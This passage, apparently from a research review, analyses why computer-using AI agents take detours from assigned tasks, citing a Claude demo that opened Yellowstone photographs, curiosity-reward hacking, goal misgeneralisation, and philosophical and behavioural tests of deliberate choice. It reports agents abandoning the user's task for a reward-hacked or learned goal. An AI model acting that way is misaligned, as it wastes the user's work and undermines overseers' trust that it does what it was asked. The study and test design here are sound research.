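Niu and colleagues report that agents became stuck on "irrelevant, perpetually novel stimuli", for example by clicking the first news item or opening video sites. The world model's error fell slightly early in training and then stayed high, so the agents evidently kept receiving the bonus. This behaviour is the closest published parallel to the Yellowstone photographs in an agent that operates a computer.

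This behaviour supports only limited conclusions. The agent's job was to explore, so it had no other task to abandon, and the researchers do not report how often it got stuck. Their reward also included terms for how much the screen changed. Switching from a text editor to a page of photographs would score well on those terms even if the world model had predicted the page perfectly. When the researchers removed the world model, the agent struggled to learn to use the desktop at all, so that test does not show what drew the successful agents to video sites. Clicking the first news item could also reflect the ordinary preference for whatever comes first.

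No developer appears to have reported training a commercial browsing agent with a novelty bonus. The training phases described in *UI-TARS* do not include one, nor do the components listed in the report on its successor. OpenAI ran its curiosity experiments on game-playing agents years before it released a browsing agent, so they are not evidence about how it trained that agent. Developers may use methods they have not published.

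Researchers still use curiosity rewards to train vision-language agents. In *What You Think is What You See*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a model describe in words what it expected to happen, then rewarded it when the next image did not match. When task rewards were sparse, this bonus raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.80 across puzzles, navigation, object manipulation and image reconstruction, none of which involved the web. The bonus tended to disappear too quickly, so the researchers periodically reset part of the system to sustain it.

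*BAMDP Shaping* calls watching the TV a reward-hacking policy, meaning one that collects the reward without doing what the designers wanted. The term also fits a browsing agent that opens video sites for a novelty bonus. Its behaviour comes from a misspecified reward rather than a misgeneralised goal. A developer would normally give the bonus only during training, so any detours after training would be a learned habit.

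An agent trained with a novelty bonus should favour unpredictable pages over beautiful ones. A plain news feed that changes every few seconds should attract it more than a beautiful photograph of a geyser. If the agent prefers the photograph, a novelty bonus is probably not the explanation.

### Playing a curious character

A developer may also want an assistant that shows interest in what people tell it, because that makes it more pleasant to talk to. Training could reward answers that ask thoughtful questions or express delight in a subject. The model would learn to continue a conversation as a curious character would, and once it could control a browser, it might continue a browsing session the same way. This would be goal misgeneralisation if the reward was correct for conversations but the curiosity carried over into work where nobody wanted it.

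This is still conjecture. Anthropic's announcement of computer use does not mention character training, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether a model trained to sound curious also clicks more irrelevant links. A developer could test this fairly simply by training two copies of a model, identical except for their character, and giving them the same browser tasks. If the curious copy wrote more enthusiastically but clicked the same links, the training would not have changed its browsing.

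A curious character should also have different tastes from an agent that responds to bright colours. It should be more interested in an article explaining why geysers erupt than in a striking desktop wallpaper, and it should take fewer detours when a system prompt assigns it a dull, businesslike role. If it were also conscientious, it would finish the code before looking at the photographs.

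## What would make a detour a deliberate choice

Training can explain how a browsing agent came to favour striking pages, but not how the agent acts on that tendency. It might click any bright picture that appears, much as a person scratches an itch. It might also work out that a gallery is two clicks away and rate a visit above the next line of code. A misgeneralised goal is compatible with both. Combining whether anyone intended the goal with how the model produced the action gives four cases:

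| | Automatic action | Deliberate action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended goal | While collecting laptop prices, the agent clicks "Next" whenever it reaches the bottom of a page | While booking a flight, it compares two airline sites and opens the one more likely to list baggage fees |
| Unintended goal | Having learned to follow prominent items, it clicks a bright banner halfway through a form | Having acquired the goal of reaching striking photographs, it weighs a gallery against the code editor and opens the gallery |

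A stray click fits none of these cases because it serves no goal. The agent that clicks the banner has a "goal" only in the loose sense that the CoinRun agent had one when it kept running right.

People often plan carefully towards goals that nobody chose for them. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors when calories were scarce, and today someone may compare bakeries and cross town for a particular cake. The trip is deliberate even though the taste is a by-product of selection for something else. The parallel with a training team is imperfect because evolution has no intentions, but an agent could likewise plan a detour carefully to reach a goal its designers never wanted it to have. Finding that the goal was accidental would therefore not show that the click was a reflex.

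### Predicting an agent from its beliefs and desires

Philosophers disagree about when a system acts for reasons. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, approaches the question by describing three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, the observer assumes it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

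Dennett argues that a system really has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. He introduced the idea a decade earlier in *Intentional Systems* (1971). One of his examples is a chess computer that will not take a knight because it "knows" that doing so would lose a rook.

An observer who took the intentional stance towards Claude in October 2024 would have started by assuming it had the desire it ought to have had, to finish the coding demonstration. The observer would then have predicted more coding, but Claude looked at photographs of Yellowstone, which is evidence against that assumption. The observer could add a desire to look at scenery, but Dennett holds that attributing a strange or harmful desire requires a special story about how the system came to have it. The training histories in the previous section could be that story, though none has much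 evidence behind it.

People rarely need such an explanation. Dennett lists entertainment among the basic desires we attribute to everyone, and we usually stop asking for reasons once someone mentions one of these. This may be why Claude's "break" sounded so natural to people who read about it.

Interpretationism turns this method of prediction into a definition of belief and desire. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply it to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). In their formulation, quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". Lederman and Mahowald point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that even very simple creatures can meet this definition.

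*AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares this view with dispositionalism, which identifies beliefs and desires with tendencies to act in certain ways. On both views, what an agent believes and desires depends on what it would do across many situations. The paper's example is a software agent that holds many conversations over a day as a party gradually takes shape. Little connects the conversations except the goal of holding the party. A browsing agent's searches, clicks and scrolls could form a similar pattern around photographs, but a single click could not.

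The forum post *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that we need the intentional stance for language models because their output is in practice indistinguishable from a person's. This argument suits conversation better than browsing. Many of the findings about clicks are simple regularities, such as a preference for the top shelf or the letter A, and an observer can predict behaviour from them without referring to desires.

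*Folk-Psychological Explanations* proposes a stricter rule, the unity condition, under which a goal explains a set of actions only if no single mechanical generalisation covers the same set. A thermostat fails this condition because one physical account explains everything it does. A browsing agent that always clicks the largest coloured block would also fail. An agent might pass if it types a search on one site, opens a menu on another and closes a pop-up on a third, and reaches photographs each time.

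Even then, different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, walk through mazes drawn in text. In some mazes it needed a key to open a door, and it always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and only one contained a key, it collected the key 67% of the time. If nothing about the routes affected its choice, it should collect the key about half the time.

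This could mean that the agent had a weak desire for keys, or that it wanted only to reach the goal and falsely believed the key would help. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which fits either explanation. Similarly, a browsing agent that opens a gallery during a coding task may want the photographs or may wrongly believe that the code needs them.

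### What the agent meant to bring about

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a formal way to tell the purpose of an action from its side effects. An agent intended an outcome of its action if an alternative action would have been at least as good had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to receive the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

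For a simple case without chance, their condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from the policy it follows, $\pi$. The right side is the utility it would expect from an alternative policy, $\hat{\pi}$, if the outcomes in $Y$ were fixed at the values they would have under $\pi$. The definition also requires $Y$ to be as small as possible, which excludes side-effects.

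Suppose a browsing agent values striking photographs on the screen at 3 and finished code at 2, and has time for only one. Opening the photo gallery also adds an entry to the browser's history, but the agent values that entry at 0.

| Situation | Open the gallery | Keep coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 3 | 2 |
| The photographs appear beside the code whatever the agent does | 3 | 5 |
| The history entry appears whatever the agent does | 3 | 2 |

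Normally the agent opens the gallery, because that is worth 3 and coding is worth 2. If the photographs would appear anyway, coding would be worth 5 and the agent would code instead, so it intended to bring the photographs onto the screen. If the history entry would be created anyway, coding would still be worth 2 and the agent would still open the gallery, so it did not intend to create the entry.

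The definition depends on the agent's own beliefs about cause and effect. If the agent clicks a link it expects to open a programming manual and a gallery appears instead, it did not intend to open the gallery. It also cannot have intended the pictures on a browser's start page to appear if it believes they appear whatever it does.

An agent can also intend a means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there. The same test can help identify information search. An agent might open a gallery because its project needs a picture of a geyser. If it keeps working on the code instead of opening the gallery when the project folder already has a suitable picture, it probably made the visit to get one.

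Ward and colleagues also give a version that uses only behaviour, because an agent's picture of cause and effect is hard to inspect. The observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. By this test, the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin were not running solely to get it, while those trained with coins in varied places did intend to get it.

The equivalent test for a browsing agent would display the photographs beside the code editor and leave the gallery link in place. An agent that had been opening the gallery to see the photographs would then have less reason to click the link. If a bright thumbnail had been triggering the click automatically, the agent would probably click as before. The photographs might distract the agent in their new position too, so this test also needs a comparison with equally prominent dull pictures.

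An intervention can easily change more than the outcome. In one of Ward and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or that naming it led GPT-4 to give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling a browsing agent that it has "already seen the Yellowstone photographs" could cause a similar problem by reminding the agent that the photographs exist.

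The behavioural version is guaranteed to match the original definition only for an agent that finds the best policy in every altered environment and changes policy only when it gains from the change. Browsing agents fall well short of this, so the experimenter would have to compare rates over many runs.

Even a clear result would show intention but not deliberation. A thermostat arguably passes the behavioural test too, because it leaves the boiler off if something else keeps the room at the desired temperature. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their test may ascribe intent to "a very broad range of systems" and say it is more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent.

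### Looking for goals inside the model

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should look for goals and beliefs in a model's internal states as well as its behaviour. He calls goals and beliefs propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes, such as belief or desire, towards a proposition, such as "the screen shows a geyser". If the concept of Yellowstone is active inside a model, the model might represent that the current page is about Yellowstone, that it should reach such a page or that it should avoid one. These would lead to different clicks, so finding the active concept would not be enough to identify the model's goal.

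Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. He illustrates it with a chess program that has the goal of winning, judges with a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, adopts the goal of making that move and makes it. For a deliberate detour, the log might contain:

- Goal: the screen shows photographs of geysers.
- Judgement (probability 0.9): opening the second search result will show them.
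- Judgement (probability 0.95): going back to the code editor will not.
- Goal: open the second search result.
- Action: click the second search result.

An automatic detour might involve only a representation of a bright object, followed by a click. Even if a log also lists a judgement about the code editor, it does not show whether that judgement influenced the click. Chalmers therefore suggests adding reason logging, which would record when one attitude played a substantial role in forming another. To establish deliberation, the log would have to show that the comparison between the gallery and the editor contributed to the click.

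Chalmers describes two ways to work out what an internal state represents. The information approach is based on what the state correlates with, such as photographs on the screen, and the use approach is based on what the state does, for example whether strengthening it makes the agent seek out photographs. A state that only tracks photographs is more like a belief about the page, whereas one that directs the agent towards them is more like a goal.

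No current method produces a full log. To train a probe, researchers must know whether the proposition is true in each training case. They can check whether a page contains a photograph, but they have no independent record of the model's goal. The text a model writes before it acts looks like a log, but Chalmers warns that it often misrepresents the model's internal processes and leaves things out.

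Arghal and colleagues provide a partial example. They trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations, then checked whether its moves made sense on the reconstructed map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on that map. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves based on an imprecise representation of the maze. But altering activations at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour, so the researchers could not show that the decoded information caused the moves.

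*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief: it should generally be true, fit with the system's other beliefs, occur across different domains and guide what the system does. Checking the last condition means looking at behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein also consider both internal representations and dispositions to act.

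### Four working criteria

These accounts suggest four criteria for deciding whether a detour was a deliberate choice:

| Criterion | What it would look like in a browsing agent | Main support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent represents alternatives | The model compares the gallery with the code editor, and the comparison affects the click | Chalmers |
| Expected results matter | The agent ignores the link once it learns that the photographs are gone | Ward and colleagues |
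| The preference holds across contexts | It reaches similar photographs from different sites, by different routes and under different prompts | Dennett, interpretationism and the unity condition |
| The agent can stop when given a reason | It returns to the code on learning that the user needs it in five minutes | Dennett, and Ward and colleagues |

Deliberation differs from simpler kinds of goal-directed action because it requires the agent to represent alternatives. Ward and colleagues' definition also mentions alternatives, but these are policies the agent could have followed, and the behavioural version lets an observer supply the whole model. Dennett's account requires no internal comparison, since the intentional stance works for anything whose behaviour it predicts. Evidence about the agent's internal processing would therefore be especially valuable for this criterion. Written reasoning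 that compares the options is weaker evidence, given Chalmers's warning about it.

The effect of expected results is easier to test by observing the agent's behaviour. Outcome devaluation, a test from animal psychology, uses the same idea. Other researchers have developed numerical measures of goal-directedness from Dennett's approach.

A consistent preference helps rule out chance or a narrow trigger as the cause of a detour, but people sometimes make a deliberate choice and never repeat it. An agent might open a gallery today after weighing up the detour, then skip it tomorrow because the task is more urgent. Consistency is therefore more useful for attributing a lasting goal than for judging whether a single click was deliberate. Whether current agents have preferences this stable has to be tested separately.

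Telling an agent to stop is a weak test of whether it can stop for a reason, because developers train agents to follow instructions and it might obey automatically. A better test would give the agent information that bears on the choice, such as a deadline or a charge for each photograph, without telling it what to do. If it carries on, the detour could still be deliberate, because people can also deliberately ignore good reasons. The criterion is whether suitable information could change the behaviour, and a single refusal doesn't show that it couldn't.

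Assuming that a detour is automatic until proved otherwise may be sensible as a provisional opinion, but a preference for the simpler explanation is not evidence. In *Reading minds in behaviour*, Bennett considers a similar choice between explanations of an animal's scream. The animal may want others to climb trees, or it may want them to think that a leopard is nearby. Bennett argues that these explanations imply different behaviour, so observations should decide between them. For a browsing agent, the experiments with colour and position already give the simpler explanation some support, whereas the available accounts of the Yellowstone photographs do not establish any of the four criteria.

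### The objection that models only predict text

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the agent chooses anything. On this view, a language model only calculates which text is likely to come next, and during a coding session that text may continue a familiar story about a bored engineer. Any choice is made by a character in the text, as in a novel, rather than by the model. Ward and colleagues take a related worry seriously, citing a warning against applying words like "believes" and "intends" to AI systems.

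The main reply is that a low-level description of a mechanism does not rule out a higher-level one. A chess computer only switches electrical signals, but some of that switching compares moves. Similarly, a language model predicts the next piece of text, and it could do this partly by comparing options. A model predicting what a careful character will do next may do better if it represents what the character wants and where each option leads. Many browsing agents were also trained with rewards for completing tasks, so predicting human text is only part of what shaped them.

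Chalmers considers a similar objection, that the facts about a system's algorithm could in principle predict everything it does. He accepts that an algorithmic explanation may predict better, but argues that it may be very hard for people to understand, would not give the system's reasons, and may miss general patterns. Someone might read every calculation behind a thousand detours without noticing that they all ended at mountain photographs. This is a good defence of talking about goals when they help us make sense of the facts, but it does not show that a particular agent has goals.

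The reply therefore shows only that next-token prediction could implement a choice. A model could also reproduce the familiar sequence of work, boredom and photographs without comparing any options. Even if it did represent and compare options, a sceptic could say that the choice belonged to the character the model was playing. That would matter in practice if the preference disappeared when the system prompt assigned a different role. If the preference persisted across many roles, it would be less plausible to attribute it to one character.

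Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a different sceptical argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They claim that a model's output needs certain kinds of intention behind it to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds. If they are correct, a sentence in which an agent explains why it opened a gallery has no literal meaning, which would be a serious problem for anyone who takes it as the agent's reason. But their argument concerns the intentions behind meaningful language. A click opens a page whether or not it means anything, so the argument does not directly rule out that a comparison of results produced the click.

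### Choice without consciousness

None of the four criteria requires the agent to enjoy the photographs. Lederman and Mahowald distinguish interpretationism from views that attitudes require consciousness or sentience, and make no claims about whether language models have either. Chalmers likewise allows for generalised attitudes that do not require a mind, such as a thermostat's goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature. He thinks a log of conscious states would be much harder to build than a log of goals, because it might require a scientific theory of how physical or computational processes give rise to consciousness.

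Many philosophers tie moral status to the capacity to feel, in which case a deliberate detour would tell us little about whether the agent matters morally. Others hold that getting what one desires is good in itself, so finding that an agent has desires would matter more. But this view needs a more demanding account of desire than one that only explains behaviour, because such an account would also give thermostats desires, and few people would say that turning off a thermostat harms it.

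## Behavioural tests that separate the explanations

Experimenters who cannot look inside a browsing agent can still change its situation and count how often it leaves its task. For example, an agent might have to fix a program in an online code editor, with a link to a gallery of Yellowstone photographs beside it, and open the gallery in 30% of runs. All six explanations can account for that rate, but they predict different changes in it when an experimenter alters the link, the gallery, the task or what the agent gives up by visiting.

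### Changing one thing at a time

The simplest test changes the link's appearance but not its meaning. The experimenter replaces the bright thumbnail with a plain line of text that names the same photographs and leads to the same gallery. If the agent then makes fewer detours, the thumbnail's appearance was contributing to them. The text link has to take up as much space as the thumbnail, because a smaller link would also receive fewer accidental clicks.

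The reverse test keeps the visual style but changes the content, so an equally large and colourful thumbnail links to a table of tax rates. If the agent still follows the link in 30% of runs, it has no special interest in scenery.

The experimenter can also make each visit use up ten of the agent's remaining steps, or empty the gallery and tell the agent it is empty. Varying the task helps identify information search, since an agent that opens the gallery only when its program needs a picture is probably doing its job. To control for capability, the experimenter lets the agent pick links by name instead of by screen coordinates, which makes misclicks almost impossible. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the detour rate.

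| Explanation | Plain link, same photographs | Bright link, dull content | Visits cost steps | Agent knows the gallery is empty | Different task | Links picked by name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Execution error | Same | Same | Same | Same | Higher on crowded pages | Lower |
| Capture by a salient element | Lower | Same | Same | Same | Higher if instructions are vague | Similar |
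| Learned proxy goal | Lower if the goal is visual | Lower if the goal is scenery | Lower if the agent weighs costs | Lower if the agent acts on expected results | Similar | Same |
| Imitation | Similar | Lower if people would not read it on a break | Depends on the character | Probably lower | Higher on long, dull tasks | Same |
| Information search | Same | Lower | Lower | Lower | Near zero if no picture is needed | Same |
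| Deliberate choice | Depends on what the agent values | Depends on what the agent values | Lower | Lower | Lower if the task is urgent | Same |

No single column in the table separates all the explanations. Information search and deliberate choice predict the same response to penalties and to an empty gallery, so only a change of task separates them. The predictions in the proxy-goal row are heavily qualified because an agent can pursue such a goal automatically or deliberately. To establish where the goal came from, an investigator needs training records or has to train further copies, because the finished agent's behaviour cannot show its origin.

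Existing studies cover parts of the table. Yu and colleagues restyled items for browsing agents, Ma and colleagues gave their models a written list of actions, and Mavali and colleagues varied how closely a distractor matched the task. They tested different agents in different settings, so their combined results do not show which explanation fits any one agent.

Each cell of the table also requires many runs. If an agent leaves its task in 1% of runs, an experimenter needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Repeating runs of one model averages out only the randomness in how it picks its actions. Training is also random, and this randomness produced opposite colour preferences in otherwise identical maze agents. Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model, but they can compare models from several companies. If all the models make the same detour, it is more likely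 to come from the page or from the human material they share. If only one model makes it, that suggests something particular to that model's training.

### When a detour has a price

Suppose that visits to the gallery now cost steps, and that the observer is considering two kinds of agent. A cue-driven agent clicks the thumbnail in 30% of runs whatever the cost. A cost-sensitive agent does so in only 5% of runs once visits are expensive. The observer watches 50 runs and sees 3 detours. The ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to this result is

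$$\frac{P(3 \text{ in } 50 \mid \text{cost-sensitive})}{P(3 \text{ in } 50 \mid \text{cue-driven})} = \left(\frac{0.05}{0.30}\right)^{3}\left(\frac{0.95}{0.70}\right)^{47} \approx 7{,}900$$

The three detours favour the cue-driven agent by 216 to 1, but the 47 runs without one favour the cost-sensitive agent by about 1.7 million to 1. Together, the 50 runs favour the cost-sensitive agent by about 7,900 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, an observer multiplies this ratio by their prior odds, so someone who had thought the cue-driven agent 100 times as likely should now favour the cost-sensitive one by about 79 to 1. If 8 of the 50 runs had included detours instead of 3, the evidence would favour the cue-driven agent, but only by 4.5 to 1.

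The ratio of 7,900 to 1 compares only two hypotheses, so it does not rule out a third. The obvious way to tell the agent how many steps a detour uses is to include a line in its instructions, such as "Each visit to the gallery uses ten steps." A model trained to follow instructions may read this as a hint to stay away. If it also detours in 5% of runs, the 3 detours are exactly as likely from this model as from an agent that is trying to save steps, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

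More conditions can separate them. The hypothetical figures below show how often each agent would open the gallery.

| What the instructions say | Cue-driven | Obedient | Cost-sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the gallery | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A visit uses no steps | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| A visit uses one step | 30% | 5% | 25% |
| A visit uses ten steps | 30% | 5% | 5% |

The obedient agent responds to the mention of the gallery, whereas the agent that tries to save steps responds to the number of steps a visit uses. Real agents are unlikely to fit either description exactly, and telling them that visits use no steps might encourage some to visit. A better test leaves the number out of the instructions, so the agent has to work it out from seeing a counter of remaining steps drop by ten when it opens the gallery.

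An agent that knows its steps are limited might also make fewer errors because it checks its clicks more carefully. The experimenter should therefore count stray clicks that land nowhere near the gallery. If these fall along with clicks on the gallery, greater care is a better explanation than the agent valuing the photographs less.

### Taking away the result

Emptying the gallery adapts a test from animal psychology called outcome devaluation. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of maze experiments, traces its use as a test for habits to the 1980s and the work of Adams, Dickinson and others. They wanted to know whether a rat presses a lever because it expects food or because pressing has become automatic. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the design:

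1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter pairs the pellets with an injection that makes the rat ill, which puts it off them. Control rats get the same pellets and injections on separate days, so they do not connect the two.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

If a rat now presses the lever less than the control rats do, it had been pressing to get the pellets, and its behaviour counts as goal-directed. A rat that presses just as much is acting from habit, since it keeps working for food it would refuse. The lever must deliver no pellets during the test, because getting an unpleasant pellet after each press might weaken even a habit.

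The experimenter must also check that the pellets lost their value. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats kept pressing the lever after the treatment but visited the food tray less often, so the illness had evidently put them off the food. Without the tray figures, their continued pressing could have been due to either a habit or a failed treatment.

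To apply the procedure to a browsing agent, the experimenter could first let it open the gallery a few times, so that its input records where the link leads. With the code editor and the link out of sight, the agent then visits the gallery by another route and finds only blank frames. In control runs, it finds blank frames on a different site instead. Next, the experimenter brings back the editor and the link, records whether the agent clicks the link, and ends the run before any page loads. To check that the agent has registered the change, the experimenter can then ask it which of the two sites still has photographs.

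This differs from the original in that the sick rat still expects pellets from the lever but no longer wants them, whereas the agent has no reason to expect photographs. Filling an animal up on its reward is a closer model. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* tested each mouse twice, once after 45 minutes with the flavoured drink it had been earning and once after 45 minutes with another flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after having their fill of the earned flavour. An experimenter could likewise show the agent the whole gallery in advance, but it is unclear whether a language model can get its fill of pictures. The extra photographs might even prompt it to keep browsing.

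Bouton's own experiments show how much the answer depends on training. In one, rats could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone. Rats that earned at least one pellet in every tone formed a habit. Rats that earned pellets in only half of the tones kept adjusting their behaviour to the pellets' value, even though the researchers kept the total number of rewards equal. Two browsing agents could similarly make the same click for different reasons.

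Habits also weaken in unfamiliar surroundings, as Bouton reports for rats moved to a different box. An agent's detour that disappears on a new website may therefore have been a habit tied to the old one rather than a stray click.

### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues ran tests of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, using mazes written out as text. They reflected, rotated and transposed the mazes, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes altered how a maze looked but not how hard it was, much as restyling a link leaves its destination the same. The model's accuracy did not change significantly under these changes, but it fell when the mazes were larger or had more walls, as expected if most of the model's mistakes came from limited skill.

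The mazes with a key tested whether the model would still take an object that had lost its use. The model took the key in 100% of runs when the maze had a locked door, but in only 17% when the door was removed. Most of the behaviour therefore depended on the key being useful, though some of it persisted when the key had no use.

In the maze without a door, 97.2% of all moves were optimal, so the key did not seem to attract the agent strongly, even though 75% of the non-optimal moves went towards it. About one move in 48 was a mistake in the direction of the key, and chance would account for some of those. When an object lies diagonally from the agent, two of the four possible moves bring the agent closer to it, so the 75% should probably be compared with a figure nearer to half than to zero.

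In the maze with two equally short paths, the model took the key in 67.3% of runs. Over roughly 100 independent runs, an even split would rarely produce a figure that far from half. But the model could have favoured that path for another reason, such as a tendency to set off in a particular direction. The researchers built a matching maze with no key, which could settle this. Their summary of the results gives the average overlap between the routes in the two mazes, about 66%, but not how often the model took the same path without the key. The overlap is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that picks its moves partly at random will also take different routes through the same maze.

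They conclude that the key lowered the model's success rate in this maze from 75.5% to 71.4%. With about 100 runs of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance. The 17% is more useful evidence of distraction, since nothing in that maze rewarded visiting the key.

### Agent or device

These comparisons rely on the experimenter to decide what a pattern of detours means. Researchers have also tried to calculate whether a goal explains a system's behaviour at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two descriptions that Langosco and colleagues later used to define goal misgeneralisation: an agent that pursues a goal, here with occasional mistakes, and a device that follows a fixed rule. If the two are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

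$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{M_g(\tau)}{M_g(\tau) + M_d(\tau)}$$

where $M_g(\tau)$ is the probability of the observed moves averaged over the possible goals, and $M_d(\tau)$ is their probability averaged over the possible rules.

Orseau and colleagues applied this to a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, each of which is a candidate goal. A rule can depend only on the triangle's last move and on what is directly in front of it.

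| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because it is longer and a simple rule would have trouble producing it. Neither description predicts the random walk well, but the method has to pick one and comes out slightly in favour of the device. A browsing agent that often misses its targets could be classified as a device for the same reason, so a version of the method for web pages would need a separate hypothesis for error.

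In another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon, then turned before arriving and went to a different one. A calculation that allows only one goal per run favours the device description by about a trillion to 1, but one that allows occasional changes of goal favours the agent description by about 700 trillion to 1. An observer who assumes that a browsing agent has a single goal throughout could therefore mistake a purposeful change of direction for a mechanical one.

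### How well a goal predicts the clicks

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the yes-or-no question into one of degree. Their measure is the improvement over random guessing that an observer gains by assuming that the system is pursuing a given utility function. For a single decision with $n$ options, it is

$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

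Here $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ is the predicted probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the system is assumed to follow the utility function. The observer uses the value of $\beta$ that gives the best predictions.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction scores −0.50 on average, against −0.69 for guessing, so the measure is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69. A mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time, but it scores zero because knowing where the cheese is does not help to predict which way it will turn.

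The always-left mouse is relevant to browsing agents because many of them favour the first item or the top row. An experimenter could randomly swap the positions of the gallery link and a plain link. An agent that follows the photographs to either side would score above zero, while one that always clicks on the left would not. The experimenter would also need to check whether the agent follows or avoids the photographs, because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69.

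The result depends heavily on what the observer measures. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any agent that behaves perfectly consistently gets the highest possible score if the "goal" is to perform exactly the actions it performs. If an agent has a goal the observer has not thought of, the score may be misleadingly low. A goal can also predict behaviour well in one setting and fail in another, as "get the coin" did for the CoinRun agents once the coin had moved. The calculation requires running alternative policies in the same environment, so recordings of past behaviour are not enough. MacDermott and colleagues tried it only in a small grid world.

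### Allowing for skill

Both calculations can confuse a lack of skill with a lack of purpose. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities should allow:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{capable}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

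The three terms are the model's average result, the result of acting at random, and the result the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gives slightly different readings each time. If random towers average 15 cm, and the model measures well enough to build a 17 cm tower but builds a 16 cm one, its score is 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

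To estimate each model's ability, Everitt and colleagues gave it the parts of the task separately, such as finding the height of a single block. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it made errors of the same size during the full task. They ran every model 30 times on each task and each part, with three, four and five blocks.

Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them. Adding "really go for it" to the instructions improved results in the tower task, but not to the level the model should have reached by fully using its abilities. Telling the model that its answer didn't matter made results worse. These wording effects are another reason to be careful with instructions that mention a cost.

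In another task, each update had a 20% chance of including a random Wikipedia passage, and each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were among the best models of early 2025, still made almost full use of their abilities. But a passage of unrelated text is a mild distraction compared with a gallery that the model can open and explore.

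The score covers only the goal in the instructions, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A model that neglects its code to look at photographs and one that gives up early could both score 0.5. Researchers could learn more about detours by applying the measure to the same coding task with and without the gallery link. If the score dropped only when the link was there, but the model did the separate parts of the task just as well with the link as without it, lack of skill would be a poor explanation for the drop.

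### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Even unlimited data from one situation may be consistent with several goals. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward from its behaviour, have studied this problem closely. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two causes of this ambiguity.

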